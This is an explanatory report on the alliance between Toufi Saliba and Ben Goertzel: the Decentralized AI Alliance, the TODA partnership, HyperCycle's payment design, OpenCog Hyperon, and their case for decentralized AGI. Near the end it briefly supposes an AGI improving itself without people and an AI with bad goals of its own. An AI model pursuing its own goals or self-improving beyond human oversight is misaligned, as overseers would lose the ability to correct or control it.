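# Toufi Saliba's collaboration with Ben Goertzel and SingularityNET on decentralized AGI

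## Who Saliba and Goertzel are, and the dated record of their alliance

Toufi Saliba is the chief executive of HyperCycle, a company building a network on which AI programs can hire and pay one another without a middleman. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, an organization with an online marketplace for AI services. They have worked together publicly since 2018. Both want many parties, rather than a single company or state, to own and run artificial general intelligence. HyperCycle came out of the projects they started for that purpose.

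### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, while narrow AI does one kind of task within a fixed framework. The two differ in how they handle unfamiliar problems. An AGI finds a solution without human intervention, as Cacioli (2019) explained in *Blockshow 2019*. There is no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". The AGI Society, a research society Goertzel leads, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

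A blockchain is a ledger, or record of transactions, that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it. Robert Moir, HyperCycle's chief science officer, described it as "a massive shared database of transactions" in DefiLlama's *A conversation with Dr. Robert Moir, Chief science officer at HyperCycle*, and complained of its expense. Ethereum and Cardano are both blockchains. TODA/IP, a protocol that Saliba co-wrote, has no shared ledger, and each digital asset carries its own proof of ownership instead.

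A token is a tradable digital unit issued on a blockchain. Tokens tied to AI services act as currency, incentive and investment at once, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain*. A buyer may want to pay for a service or may only hope that the price will rise, and an observer can't tell which from the price alone. The market for AI and decentralized computing tokens is small, at roughly 1–2% of the value of all crypto assets, and it has academic critics. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, reviewed the leading projects to see whether they offer anything beyond ordinary centralized AI services. The paper's subtitle raises the question of whether decentralized AI, in which many independent owners hold the hardware, software and control, is an illusion.

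SingularityNET, launched in 2017, sells access to AI agents, which are programs that take requests, do tasks and can call on other programs. In a description quoted by Cacioli, Goertzel says the agents serve both outside customers and each other. An agent can advertise what it does, search for other agents that meet given criteria, and rate the quality of their work. Customers pay in tokens. Goertzel hopes that many modest agents, combined in this way, will form an intelligence greater than the sum of its parts.

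### Two careers

Goertzel was born in Brazil to American parents and earned a doctorate in mathematics in the 1980s. He now leads the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, according to the biography on his website. He is probably best known to the general public for his work on the humanoid robot Sophia. He led the team behind its software as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*.

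Goertzel's interest in decentralization long predates SingularityNET. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reprints a talk in which he reviewed his earlier systems. In 1995 he put up a web page announcing a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform, although he was still too young to stand. In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, an attempt to run large numbers of self-organizing, pattern-recognizing programs across the internet, but the computers and networks of the time could not support it. He then moved to a more tightly structured system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, and later to OpenCog and its current rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon, which he regards as a route to AGI.

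In the same talk, Goertzel said that his early designs, which combined strong encryption with distributed processing, were "strongly reminiscent" of ledger-free systems like TODA. He said he had never thought of using a copied ledger of every transaction because it so obviously would not scale. He was speaking in 2023, nearly four years after he partnered with TODA, so hindsight may have made the designs seem more similar than they were. His account still helps explain why Saliba's protocol appealed to him.

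Saliba's background is in security and network protocols, and much of the record of it comes from Saliba himself. In an interview with Pandey, *Toufi Saliba 하이퍼사이클 분산형 AI 네트워크 설계자*, published in Korean by the technology site HackerNoon, he described a series of AI projects centred on cryptography or cybersecurity, some of which failed. He said he first cashed out of a company in 2002, in his early twenties. He also described himself as global chair of international protocols for AI security at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. CoinDesk's *Toufi Saliba*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference, also mentions the IEEE post, but speakers commonly supply such biographies themselves, so it adds little. An article Saliba wrote for AI for Good, a site run by the UN's telecommunications agency, lists earlier positions at Toda Algorand and PrivacyShell and a chairmanship under the practitioners'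 board of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society.

### The Decentralized AI Alliance, 2018

The earliest record of the alliance dates from 15 May 2018, when ACM (2018) announced AiDecentralized, a one-day conference in Toronto on joining AI with blockchain technology. The listed speakers included Goertzel, as head of SingularityNET; Saliba, as co-author of the Toda protocol; and Silvio Micali, a Turing Award winner and creator of the Algorand blockchain.

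The two men announced the Decentralized AI Alliance (DAIA) at the conference on 22 May. Its founding partners were SingularityNET and AI Decentralized, an ACM initiative that Saliba had founded to bring AI and blockchain practitioners together. Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNET and AI Decentralized Create New Industry Group* mentions an earlier organizing meeting at Hong Kong Science Park in March 2018, arranged by SingularityNET's co-founder Simone Giacomelli. Members were to coordinate standards, protocols and interfaces, and to receive legal and management guidance. Shared projects under discussion included AI tools for cybersecurity, managing reputations on decentralized networks, and checking the properties of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

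The founders contrasted the alliance with the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had formed in 2016. Goertzel called DAIA a movement for "wresting control of the world's AI" from big companies and governments. Associations Now's *New Alliance Aims to Decentralize AI With Blockchain* (2018) quoted him alongside Saliba, who talked about ways to pay people for building AI that serves the greater good.

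An affiliated fund was also to support 100 projects over two years, with up to $2 million for each of the first 50, or up to $100 million for those 50. Neither Crowdfund Insider nor the VentureBeat report reproduced in LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Chairman, Co-Founder) at Decentralized AI Alliance (DAIA)* names an investor in the fund.

The press coverage provides less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests, because the outlets printed the same statements from the founders, and Associations Now took its quotations from the other two. ACM's notice is a separate source, but it covers the conference and does not mention the alliance, so ACM's name on the event is not evidence that it endorsed DAIA or its fund. The alliance did later exist in some form. NEO News Today's *Effect.AI announces partnership with Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Alliance (DAIA)*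 reported that a partner had joined, and named Goertzel and Saliba as the founders. In 2019, Goertzel's biography in Milken Institute's *Ben Goertzel* still listed him as DAIA's chairman. Neither item shows whether the fund ever paid anything out.

### TODA and Todalarity, 2019–2020

In autumn 2019, the relationship moved from an industry group to a technical partnership. SingularityNET and its commercial offshoot, Singularity Studio, partnered with TODA.Network and TODAQ, according to the announcement reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *SingularityNET and TODA partner to create scalable platforms for decentralized AI*. Saliba was by then chief executive of TODA.Network.

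The engineers' task was to build "Singularity-on-TODA", a version of the marketplace in which agents could deal with each other over the TODA protocol instead of Ethereum. SingularityNET expected TODA to let it handle far more traffic. According to The Cryptonomist, Goertzel said his team had tested a first working prototype. SingularityNET planned from the start to run on several networks at once, so the Ethereum version, then in beta, would continue, and agents on either system would be able to communicate with each other.

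The business side of the partnership was Todalarity, a new company meant to help AI startups bring their products into both ecosystems. Goertzel and Saliba presented it in a three-part series on SingularityNET's blog, "The Todalarity is Here". SingularityNET's *AGI Podcast* lists Goertzel as the sole author of the first part, on SingularityNET and TODA as the core of an "emerging global brain". It credits Saliba, Dann Toliver and Goertzel with the second, on the companies growing up around TODA, and Goertzel and Saliba with the third, on the accelerator itself.

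They took the plan to the BlockShow conference that November. Saliba told the audience that 90% of the projects they would find by searching for blockchain or decentralized AI were scams, and that another 9% were not really innovating. He called Goertzel the remaining 1%. Goertzel said that TODA seemed able to overcome the limits he had run into on Ethereum. He spoke of taking in about 100 startups, and of "working with" Cisco, the insurer PICC and Domino's to bring them on board, but he did not say that they had signed. Cacioli gave January 2020 as the launch date.

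On 17 January 2020 SingularityNET released *The Todalarity is Here* (2020), a 56-minute podcast episode with Saliba. The accompanying text still promises listeners only an understanding of what the two projects could do together, and it names no startup that had joined.

### The launch of HyperCycle, 2022

Two years later, the idea of running SingularityNET's agents on TODA's technology returned under a new name. On 2 February 2022, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, Goertzel announced "the Hypercycle initiative". The main document is SingularityNET's press release, which Coinspeaker ran as sponsored content under the title *SingularityNET Launches Development of New, Ledgerless Cardano Sidechain Specialized for Decentralized AI* (2022).

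In that release, HyperCycle was a "layer 2" network that would process transactions quickly and cheaply by itself and report only summaries to a base blockchain, Cardano. SingularityNET was to contribute proof of reputation, a method for deciding which participants to trust, and TODA was to contribute its data structures and core algorithms. Development was at an early stage and would pick up in the second quarter of the year. Goertzel described the network as essential for SingularityNET to deliver beneficial AGI, because existing blockchains were too slow and costly.

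Coinspeaker posted the release on 31 January, two days before the speech. Security MEA's *SingularityNET announced Hypercycle initiative at LEAP 2022* (2022) came out after the conference. Its text is nearly identical apart from the past tense and an added point about MeTTa, the programming language of OpenCog Hyperon, so the two articles count as one source. KAUST, a Saudi university and partner of the event, confirmed the conference and gave its dates as 1–3 February 2022.

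A press release like this is good evidence of when an organization made a claim and whom it meant to put in charge, but it can't show that the software worked or that the organization kept to its plan. The release lists four ways in which HyperCycle would be the "first" network of its type, but SingularityNET made these claims before it had built the network.

### Project, spin-off or partner

In January 2022 HyperCycle was a SingularityNET project with shared leadership and staff. SingularityNET issued the announcement, supplied the press contact and described the network as infrastructure for its own mission. Saliba, introduced in the release as a co-founder of TODA, was to lead the project "along with Dr. Goertzel", with technical staff from the SingularityNET and TODA ecosystems.

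Saliba's own account starts later. He told Pandey that he took over as leader of Hypercycle.ai in October 2022, and in the same answer he described the venture's growth in less than a year since its founding. HyperCycle's beginning could therefore be dated to early or late 2022, or to 2019 if the Singularity-on-TODA prototype counts. February probably marks the public start of a technical project, and October the start of Saliba's time at the head of a company. If so, "spin-off" is a fair description in the everyday sense. In the legal sense, it would imply that SingularityNET or its owners held a stake in the new company, and the announcements do not mention one. They also give no figure for tokens set aside for SingularityNET or Goertzel. A shareholder register or token allocation table would settle the question.

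By October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues were describing Hyperon and HyperCycle as separate systems. They treated HyperCycle as a future integration that Hyperon could run without. Goertzel has held the title of chief AI scientist at HyperCycle, but the title does not indicate ownership.

It is unclear whether these ties still hold in 2026. In November 2025 SecurityBrief Asia quoted Goertzel as chief executive of both SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, which SingularityNET formed in 2024 with two other crypto organizations, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. DL Research interviewed him about ASI:Chain, a blockchain that he was by then promoting as different from existing infrastructure. ASI:Chain's role is close to the one he had given HyperCycle in 2022, so SingularityNET may no longer depend on Saliba's network. The two sides may still be working together, though,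 because SingularityNET had planned since 2019 to use several networks.

### Joint appearances

- 22 May 2018: AiDecentralized conference, Toronto
- November 2019: BlockShow 2019
- 2021: AGI summit talks
- Early 2024: Beneficial AGI Summit, Panama
- May 2024: Mindplex podcast

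## What the technical documents describe

In the designs Saliba and Goertzel have described, HyperCycle carries requests and payments between AI programs with different owners, and OpenCog Hyperon does the reasoning. Saliba has explained HyperCycle mostly in conversation, so readers have to infer some of its workings from interviews and papers on related systems. Goertzel and his colleagues have written about Hyperon at length.

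### Two programs and a job worth 0.01 cent

Saliba's usual example, which he gave on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show in 2024 (*Transcript of EP 259*), is a translation job. Agent A has a page of Italian, and agent B, a stranger to A, translates Italian into English. If A promises to pay later, B may never get the money, but if A pays first, B may never do the work. People solve this with a third party such as a bank, but Saliba argues that this is too slow and too expensive for AI agents. He values the page at about 0.01 cent and expects an agent to move on if it gets no response within 100 milliseconds.

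He is right about the cost of card payments. Rutt, the host, estimated that each one costs at least 25 cents, which would pay for translating 2,500 pages.

The argument about time is weaker. Saliba said that a message to a firm like Visa would take more than 200 milliseconds each way, because nothing travels faster than light. But light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, enough to go halfway round the globe in about 100 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and computers along the way add delay, but a payment firm with a data centre nearby could answer much sooner. And if agent A is in Toronto and agent B is in Singapore, the request alone uses up most of A's 100 milliseconds, whoever handles the payment.

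### The job step by step

Saliba's account to The Jim Rutt Show gives this sequence:

1. **Request.** A sends B the page with a signed payment attached. The payment is a file of less than 63 kilobytes, which specifies the work and gives B the 0.01 cent on condition that B completes it.
2. **Ownership check.** B already holds the network's global hash, a 32-character fingerprint of all transactions up to the last update. B checks A's file against it to see whether A owns the money.
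3. **Work.** B translates the page and returns it.
4. **Proof of work done.** B keeps a cryptographic record of the finished job, which meets the condition on the payment. Bitcoin's "proof of work" is something else, a race between computers to solve puzzles.
5. **New global hash.** B submits a hash of the transaction, and the network combines it with everyone else's. After 10 to 15 seconds the new global hash is out and B can spend the money.

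Step 5 combines the hashes using a Merkle tree. The network joins hashes into pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left. B can prove that its transaction was included by showing only the hashes along its own branch. For a million transactions that is about 20 hashes, so nobody needs the whole list. A device that stores 32 characters every 10 to 15 seconds accumulates only about 70 to 100 megabytes a year, however busy the network is. HyperCycle's Robert Moir told DL News that this single hash per "heartbeat" is essentially all the network shares.

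Step 2 has a gap. B can tell from the latest global hash that A owned the money at the last update, but not whether A has since sent it to someone else. Saliba says double spending is impossible because each payment file has a unique number that no two devices can use in the same block of time. That explains why only one payment would survive, but not how B could find out about the others before starting work. B may decide that 0.01 cent is worth the risk, but a cheat who sent the same payment to 10,000 agents at once would get $1 worth of translation for 0.01 cent.

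Step 4 is also limited, because a hash can show that B produced a particular text but not that the text is a good translation. A has to rely on B's reputation for quality. Saliba told the Mindplex Podcast that an agent would also be able to prove its reputation cryptographically.

### Waiting, leaving and scaling up

The wait matters most when the same coin is spent several times in a row. Suppose A pays B, B pays C with the same coin, and C pays D with it. B and C must each wait for a new global hash, so the coin takes 20 to 30 seconds to reach D. An agent with a reserve of other coins can avoid the delay by spending those while it waits. If it receives and spends 100 coins a second, each worth 0.01 cent, it needs a reserve of only 10 to 15 cents.

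The waiting time is uncertain. Saliba gave 3 to 15 seconds on the Mindplex Podcast, while Toda.Network gives 60 seconds on its website. The figures may refer to different versions of the protocol, since the website describes HyperCycle's version as 3.0, which is still in progress. At 60 seconds, the coin would need two minutes to reach D.

Withdrawing money costs about $1, which is the income from 10,000 translation jobs. To keep that fee to 1% of a withdrawal, an agent would have to withdraw $100 at a time, or the income from a million jobs. The network therefore suits agents that spend most of their earnings on other agents.

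The fee pays for running an Ethereum smart contract, which also holds the money. After Rutt asked several times on The Jim Rutt Show who had custody of the dollars, Saliba explained that a node's owner deposits USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, and that the contract never releases more than it received. HYPC, HyperCycle's own token, carries the money between nodes. Saliba compared it to an armoured truck, which has its own price but exists to carry cash. USDC still depends on the company that issues it. Saliba acknowledged on the Mindplex Podcast that whoever provided the dollars would be the weakest link, and said Bitcoin would be more secure.

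The size of the payment file limits how cheap a job can be. Saliba said that all the proof arrives in the first network packet. A 63-kilobyte file just fits into the largest packet the internet protocol allows, but most connections carry packets of about 1.5 kilobytes and would split the file into more than 40 of them. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price for data leaving a cloud provider, sending the file costs about 0.0006 cent. That is 6% of the price of the translated page, but more than 500 times the 0.000001 cent that Saliba also described as a workable payment.

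Toda.Network claims a capacity of one transaction a second for 780 users and 1,000 a second for 780,000. At that rate, each user adds enough capacity for one transaction every 13 minutes. Saliba has imagined a billion nodes, which would handle about 1.3 million transactions a second. He has also spoken of trillions of transactions a second, and a single trillion would require 780 trillion devices. HyperCycle's version may do better, but he didn't give a new ratio of users to transactions in either podcast.

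### How an asset carries its own history

Academic papers describe this type of asset as "unforgeable, stateful, and oblivious" (USO). In *A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments*, Goodell, Toliver and Nakib (2021) proposed using it for digital money issued by central banks. Dann Toliver also co-authored TODA. *Benchmarking the performance of a self-custody, non-ledger-based, obliviously managed digital payment system* (2024) gives TODA as the example of the type and compares a USO asset to a piece of paper.

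*A Protocol for Compliant, Obliviously Managed Electronic Transfers* (2025) sets out how a related design works. Call the asset Aₙ₋₁ before a transfer. Its owner writes an update that includes a hash of Aₙ₋₁, signs it to make Uₙ, and joins it to the end of the asset:

Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ‖ Uₙ

The owner also registers the update with a record keeper and receives a proof of inclusion, pₙ, which shows that the update is in the record. The asset's complete proof of provenance is the collection of these receipts:

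Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∪ {pₙ}, starting from P₀ = ∅

The record has one entry for each key, so an owner can't register two different transfers under the same one.

In this design, the evidence grows with every transfer. If HyperCycle's files also grow this way, it needs a method to keep a heavily used coin under 63 kilobytes, and Saliba did not explain one on either podcast.

"No third party" also has a limited meaning in this design. The record keeper is essentially a notary that can't hold or read the asset but must register each change. *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) describes a ledger with the same limited purpose. HyperCycle spreads the notary's job across the network's devices, which Saliba calls "witnessing" and says takes about 1% of the effort. B therefore doesn't depend on any particular firm, but does depend on the other devices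 to witness the payment.

TODAQ says in *Five years & thousands of R&D hours later...the TODA Protocol achieves decentralisation* that the protocol's first commercial version, finished in summer 2019, was centralized. Customers had to connect to TODAQ's system and couldn't take proof of their assets outside it. Work to decentralize it began in early 2020, a few months after SingularityNET partnered with TODAQ and TODA.Network.

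### What prepaid channels already do

The Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin, already offers fast small payments without recording each one on the blockchain. Two parties open a channel by locking up some bitcoin on the blockchain, then pay each other by signing updated balances. The receiver can spend the money again almost at once, and only opening or closing the channel requires a blockchain transaction. People without a direct channel can pay each other through others who have one.

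For two agents that trade regularly, a payment channel is probably better than waiting 10 to 15 seconds. It is less useful to strangers who will deal with each other only once, because opening a channel costs far more than 0.01 cent, and paying through intermediaries requires a route with enough money in it.

Moir told DL News that Lightning still needs a ledger and channels set up in advance, whereas HyperCycle needs neither. That is true of payments inside HyperCycle, but users still need a ledger to move dollars in or out. TODA/IP's advantage is therefore narrower than a comparison with Visa suggests, and lies mainly in one-off payments between strangers. Saliba treats Lightning as an option that HyperCycle's nodes can use.

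### Inside a node

Saliba told The Jim Rutt Show that a HyperCycle node has three main parts:

- **Virtual machine:** runs code and communicates with the outside. It supports Python, which most AI developers know, and Ethereum's own format.
- **Transaction machine:** makes the payments, using TODA/IP, Lightning or even Visa.
- **AI machine (AIM):** provides the AI service itself, such as translation.

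Owners can replace each part with an alternative, which makes a node less dependent on TODA/IP. But this also means that payments work without a middleman only if the chosen transaction machine supports it.

HyperCycle's *Developer Build Guide* describes a more conventional arrangement. The customer can ask for a cost estimate, then signs a request. A program called the Node Manager checks the signature and sends the request to an AIM, which does the work and reports its usage. The Node Manager, which handles all payments, then deducts the charge from the customer's balance. This resembles a prepaid account more than a coin attached to a request. The guide may be describing how outside customers use a node, while Saliba was describing payments between nodes, but it leaves out the blockchain internals that would confirm or rule this out.

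The network's foundations have also changed since the 2022 announcement, when the plan was for HyperCycle to send summaries to Cardano. CryptoSlate's *About HyperCycle* describes a "Layer 0++" architecture that sits beneath ordinary blockchains. On the Mindplex Podcast, Goertzel argued that a network linking many blockchains shouldn't depend on any one of their ledgers. HyperCycle still uses ledgers for peripheral functions. Its *Articles* for 2025 and 2026 cover converting HYPC from Ethereum to the company's own network and selling node licences on Base, another public ledger.

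### White papers and audits

Rutt complained to Saliba that there was little documentation for HyperCycle or TODA. Saliba pointed him to two white papers on HyperCycle's website, a general one about the ecosystem and a "core" one for developers, which he said also explains the hash tree in more detail.

Other public documents are less complete. Saliba and Toliver published a summary of the TODA protocol on GitHub, but it gives recommendations rather than definitive implementation details, and readers have to request the appendixes. Some of the code is also closed. HyperCycle split into two operations in November 2024, and the one under the TODA team was to keep both open and closed source components, according to *HyperCycle Announces Strategic Split into Two Distinct Operations* (2024).

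Saliba said on The Jim Rutt Show that the contract holding users' money had passed two audits. On the Mindplex Podcast he said that everything HyperCycle released had been through at least one. He didn't name an auditor or describe any findings. An audit of the contract could show that deposits are safe from certain bugs, but it wouldn't test the global hash or the claim about double spending. To check those, an outside engineer would need to know the rule for choosing between two conflicting payments and how many dishonest devices the network can tolerate.

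### Hyperon: knowledge that can rewrite itself

Hyperon deals with knowledge and reasoning. Its central component, the Atomspace, stores facts, beliefs and programs as nodes and links. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two nodes, such as "Plato" and "human". An Atomspace link can join any number of nodes and also point to other links, so the system can represent a statement about a statement, such as someone's belief that Plato is human. Goertzel and colleagues call this structure a metagraph.

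Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, works by matching patterns in the Atomspace. Suppose the Atomspace stores the fact that Plato is human and the rule that any x that is human is mortal. A programmer can ask for conclusions from any rule whose condition matches a known fact. The interpreter matches the rule's condition to the fact by setting x to Plato, and returns the conclusion that Plato is mortal. The same process can work backwards from a result to the inputs that would produce it.

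MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace alongside facts, so a program can inspect and rewrite its own code. Alexey Potapov, one of the language's designers, argues that this would be much harder with rules written in Python, because the system couldn't reason about them as knowledge. But programmers can redefine almost anything, even the equals sign, and Adam Vandervorst, another developer, warned that this can make code hard to understand without better tools.

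Neural networks connect to Hyperon through a shared interface. Developers can wrap a large language model so that the rest of Hyperon can query it like another Atomspace, with software translating between formal patterns and ordinary language. One system could have several of these "neural lobes". Potapov favours using them as specialized skills controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning.

In 2023 he identified the two main difficulties as expanding the Atomspace to hold as much information as a language model absorbs and avoiding the brittleness of hand-written symbolic rules. A prototype spread 300 million nodes and links across five servers. Its developers found the response times encouraging, but they had tried only simple AI algorithms and had not yet built the prototype into MeTTa's interpreter.

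### The plan to join the systems

Goertzel and colleagues planned to connect Hyperon to four decentralized tools:

- **SingularityNET**, to coordinate AI agents
- **NuNet**, a SingularityNET spin-off, to match programs with available hardware
- **HyperCycle**, to carry secure messages between programs
- **Rholang**, a language for running many processes at once, to execute programs across different machines

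Each piece of Hyperon, such as a local Atomspace with its interpreter, would become a SingularityNET agent inside a HyperCycle AI machine. A NuNet node would manage where it ran. The system would contact other agents by translating a MeTTa script into Rholang and sending the message over HyperCycle. The team expected the tools to go from early test versions to full production between 2023 and 2025. SingularityNET was to focus on hosting knowledge graphs for particular fields in 2024, and then on connecting outside AI services to Hyperon as plug-ins.

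Hyperon "can operate perfectly well without any of these", they wrote. Without them, it would run on central server farms behind firewalls, and parts with different owners would be hard to join. HyperCycle would therefore contribute more to ownership and security than to the reasoning itself.

Rholang also handles records quite differently from TODA. Rholang's developer, Lucius Greg Meredith, described a network in which every node keeps a copy of the same program state, so the others can carry on if one fails. TODA/IP avoids such shared copies. The team named HyperCycle as one of several systems that could link Meredith's nodes.

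Engineers from SingularityNET and HyperCycle revised the plan at a workshop in Istanbul in 2024, which Goertzel described on the Mindplex Podcast. A HyperCycle node would use a virtual machine written in Rholang. One AI machine would run Hyperon in memory, another would run the Atomspace across several computers, and others would run neural networks. Other components would connect the node to SingularityNET and NuNet, so it could work with all three networks. NuNet could also suggest programs to other nodes with suitable hardware.

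Goertzel said that SingularityNET could already coordinate copies of Hyperon on different machines. He wanted HyperCycle so that much smaller agents could do the same. He also wanted to encrypt individual functions within a program, so that one knowledge graph could hold private information from many parties. He said that the design "still needs some work" and that training large neural networks would stay in central facilities. Logical reasoning and evolutionary learning could run on scattered machines, including home computers and phones.

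## What Saliba and Goertzel argue, together and apart

Saliba and Goertzel made their case together on the Mindplex Podcast in May 2024. The published transcript credits many of Goertzel's remarks to the host, Lisa Rein, but the content usually shows that he is speaking, as when the speaker describes decades of his own work on OpenCog. Saliba explained his side at greater length that September on The Jim Rutt Show. The two men agree on who should own AGI but differ more on what it is and how it will come about.

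### The shared case

Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. Nobody can trust a single owner with it, even one who means well today.
3. The decentralized network has to exist before AGI does.

Goertzel said on the podcast that the exact date of AGI didn't matter, because people had to start on the infrastructure now whether it was two or even fifteen years away, though not if it was a century away. In 2025 he gave a range of one to three years in Cointelegraph's *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*. Saliba expected AGI before 2029, the year the futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted.

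Saliba argues that a company with good intentions today can't promise to have them tomorrow. He would ask each leading developer whether it would be happy for a rival to reach AGI first, and he expects them all to say no. He also compared a company controlling a superintelligence to a mosquito controlling a city. That comparison counts against decentralized control too, because a billion mosquitoes couldn't control the city either.

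Goertzel gave the main argument for building the decentralized network first, which is that it will be too late to start once someone has AGI. Hyperon could run on Google's servers as well as on scattered home computers, so its design doesn't determine who owns it. He said he could himself show that the system is clever, raise billions of dollars and build a bigger version that he controlled. At some point, government officials would come and offer their "partnership".

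The history of the internet weakens this argument, because the open network came first and control still became concentrated. Goertzel told Cointelegraph that the internet was decentralized in the 1990s, and that he didn't foresee companies like Google, Facebook and Tencent building huge centralized copies of it. He has also said he would like AGI to spread as the internet or Linux did, according to TWIML's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?*. Anyone can copy Linux, but the largest technology companies run it in their own data centres. An early network may be necessary, but it isn't enough to keep control decentralized.

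The case also depends on nobody being able to slow AGI down. Goertzel considers a pause implausible because any country that stopped would fall behind economically and militarily. He argued for "decentralized acceleration" in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. If governments could agree to slow down, that would be a third option besides central ownership and a race to decentralize.

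Saliba and Goertzel both argue that central control of AGI is worse than decentralization, but neither says that decentralization guarantees a good result. Saliba said on the podcast that nobody could promise that an AGI would benefit humanity, even if it were decentralized. Goertzel said, "Decentralized structures are not a magical path to safety." Saliba's evidence against central control is that nobody has shown a centralized system to be safer, but nobody has shown a decentralized one to be safer either. Goertzel relies partly on the maxim that power corrupts, which is a reason to worry about human owners but doesn't cover an AI with bad goals of its own.

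Rutt also objected that Google, the Chinese military or the US National Security Agency might reach AGI before any decentralized project, as Goertzel had admitted to him. Saliba replied that he works on the network and knows how fast it is progressing, but that doesn't show how fast its competitors are progressing.

### Two definitions of AGI

Saliba imagines asking a machine what it would need to become ten times faster. If it answers that it needs ten days and a billion dollars, but no people, he would call it AGI. The machine doesn't have to think like a person, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to fly like a bird. People might still beat it at some skills, but he thinks that won't matter if it can keep improving itself.

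Goertzel defined general intelligence in a 1991 book as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Goertzel and colleagues explain that he tried to measure complexity with algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a related measure in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

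Here π is the AI, V is the total reward it can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity. An AI gets a high score by doing well in many environments. Simpler environments count more, because 2^(−K) shrinks as K grows.

Goertzel later loosened his definition under the influence of David Weinbaum, whose doctoral thesis described "open-ended intelligence". In Weinbaum's account, an intelligent system maintains itself as a distinct individual while trying to become something more, and its goals come and go. Goertzel recognized his own habit of setting and dropping goals in this account, and he now thinks general intelligence may have no crisp definition. On the podcast he instead offered a practical test, in which a single system would have to do science at Stephen Hawking's level, make art at the level of Prince or Picasso, and talk meaningfully about what it was doing.

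A machine could meet one definition but not the other. A system that was brilliant at AI engineering but poor at everything else might meet only Saliba's. One that matched people at every intellectual task could meet only Goertzel's if it still needed their help to improve.

Saliba's condition that the machine needs no people is also less strict than it sounds, because people would make most of the chips and electricity it bought with its billion dollars. If AGI emerged from a network of agents with different owners, it isn't clear which machine he would ask.

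Saliba and Goertzel agree that self-improvement matters, but Saliba thinks it is what makes a machine an AGI. Goertzel sees it as something a capable AGI could do. He expects that a Hyperon system able to write good code could write its own successors, which might lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Design and emergence

Saliba expects AI agents to hire each other for the skills they lack. In one of his examples, a robot that can't read the Aramaic sign on a door finds an agent with a proven record in Aramaic and learns within 50 milliseconds that it should push. Each exchange makes an agent slightly more capable, and he thinks general intelligence could emerge from enormous numbers of them. He doesn't expect any single component, including a large language model, to become AGI by itself. He compares HyperCycle to the brain's synapses, which connect neurons but don't do the neurons' work.

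Goertzel has spent most of his career on individual AI systems. He designed Hyperon so that it could be a complete mind or one part of a larger system. He concluded from the recent success of neural networks that old algorithms can do far better with much more data and computing power, and he hopes the same will happen with OpenCog's methods. His route to AGI therefore depends mainly on scaling up a particular design.

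This is a difference of emphasis, because Goertzel was writing about an emergent "global brain" long before he met Saliba. In his version, powerful AGI systems spread over a decentralized network would serve as the brain's cognitive hub. Saliba used the same phrase for AGI in a 2025 interview with Pandey, *How HyperCycle Is Building the Internet for AI*. But Saliba is willing to connect any AI, open or closed source, whereas Goertzel wants a mind of his own design to play a leading part.

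### Profit and big technology companies

Saliba relies on self-interest to bring people in. He calls this "hacking Moloch". Technologists use "Moloch" to mean competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. Developers would join because the network lets their AI earn a little more or buy help from other agents, and decentralization would follow as a side effect.

Saliba says small owners would have one natural advantage. If a customer in Texas needs a quick answer, a modest computer in the same neighbourhood could respond before the world's largest computer in Japan. But large companies can also put computers near their customers, so this only helps against distant rivals.

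Under Saliba's more unusual plan for Microsoft, the company's AI would "leak" into the HyperCycle network without anyone asking permission. For example, a business that pays Microsoft 8 cents to extract the text from a scanned document might connect that service to HyperCycle and charge other agents 10 cents. Saliba thinks Microsoft would have no reason to object because it would still get its money.

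Saliba told The Jim Rutt Show that he and Goertzel used to see centralized companies as enemies. He now thinks of Microsoft as 160,000 future nodes and Facebook as 180,000. He had given 180,000 for Microsoft on the Mindplex Podcast, so the numbers are probably illustrative. He takes the same approach to banks and ordinary blockchains. HyperCycle restricts its payments to AI work so that neither group will see it as a threat to their business with human customers.

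This does little to spread control, though it may be good diplomacy. In the example, Microsoft receives 80% of the money and keeps the AI. It can also raise its price, change its terms or close the account. Saliba suggests that owners protect themselves by dividing their nodes among several cloud companies, so that each company could switch off only its own share. This protects software the owner holds, but doesn't secure access to a model that only Microsoft has.

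Goertzel also sees an economic opening. He said most of the AGI economy doesn't exist yet, so today's wealthy don't own it, and they are too busy guarding what they have to think about who will own it. But he is more wary of commerce than Saliba is. According to an interview summary from Info-Tech Research Group, he discussed how corporate incentives both drive innovation and limit true AGI research. In the Hyperon paper, he and his colleagues accept that a company will always have mixed motives. He still thinks ethical commercial work could teach an early AGI to balance its values against practical demands.

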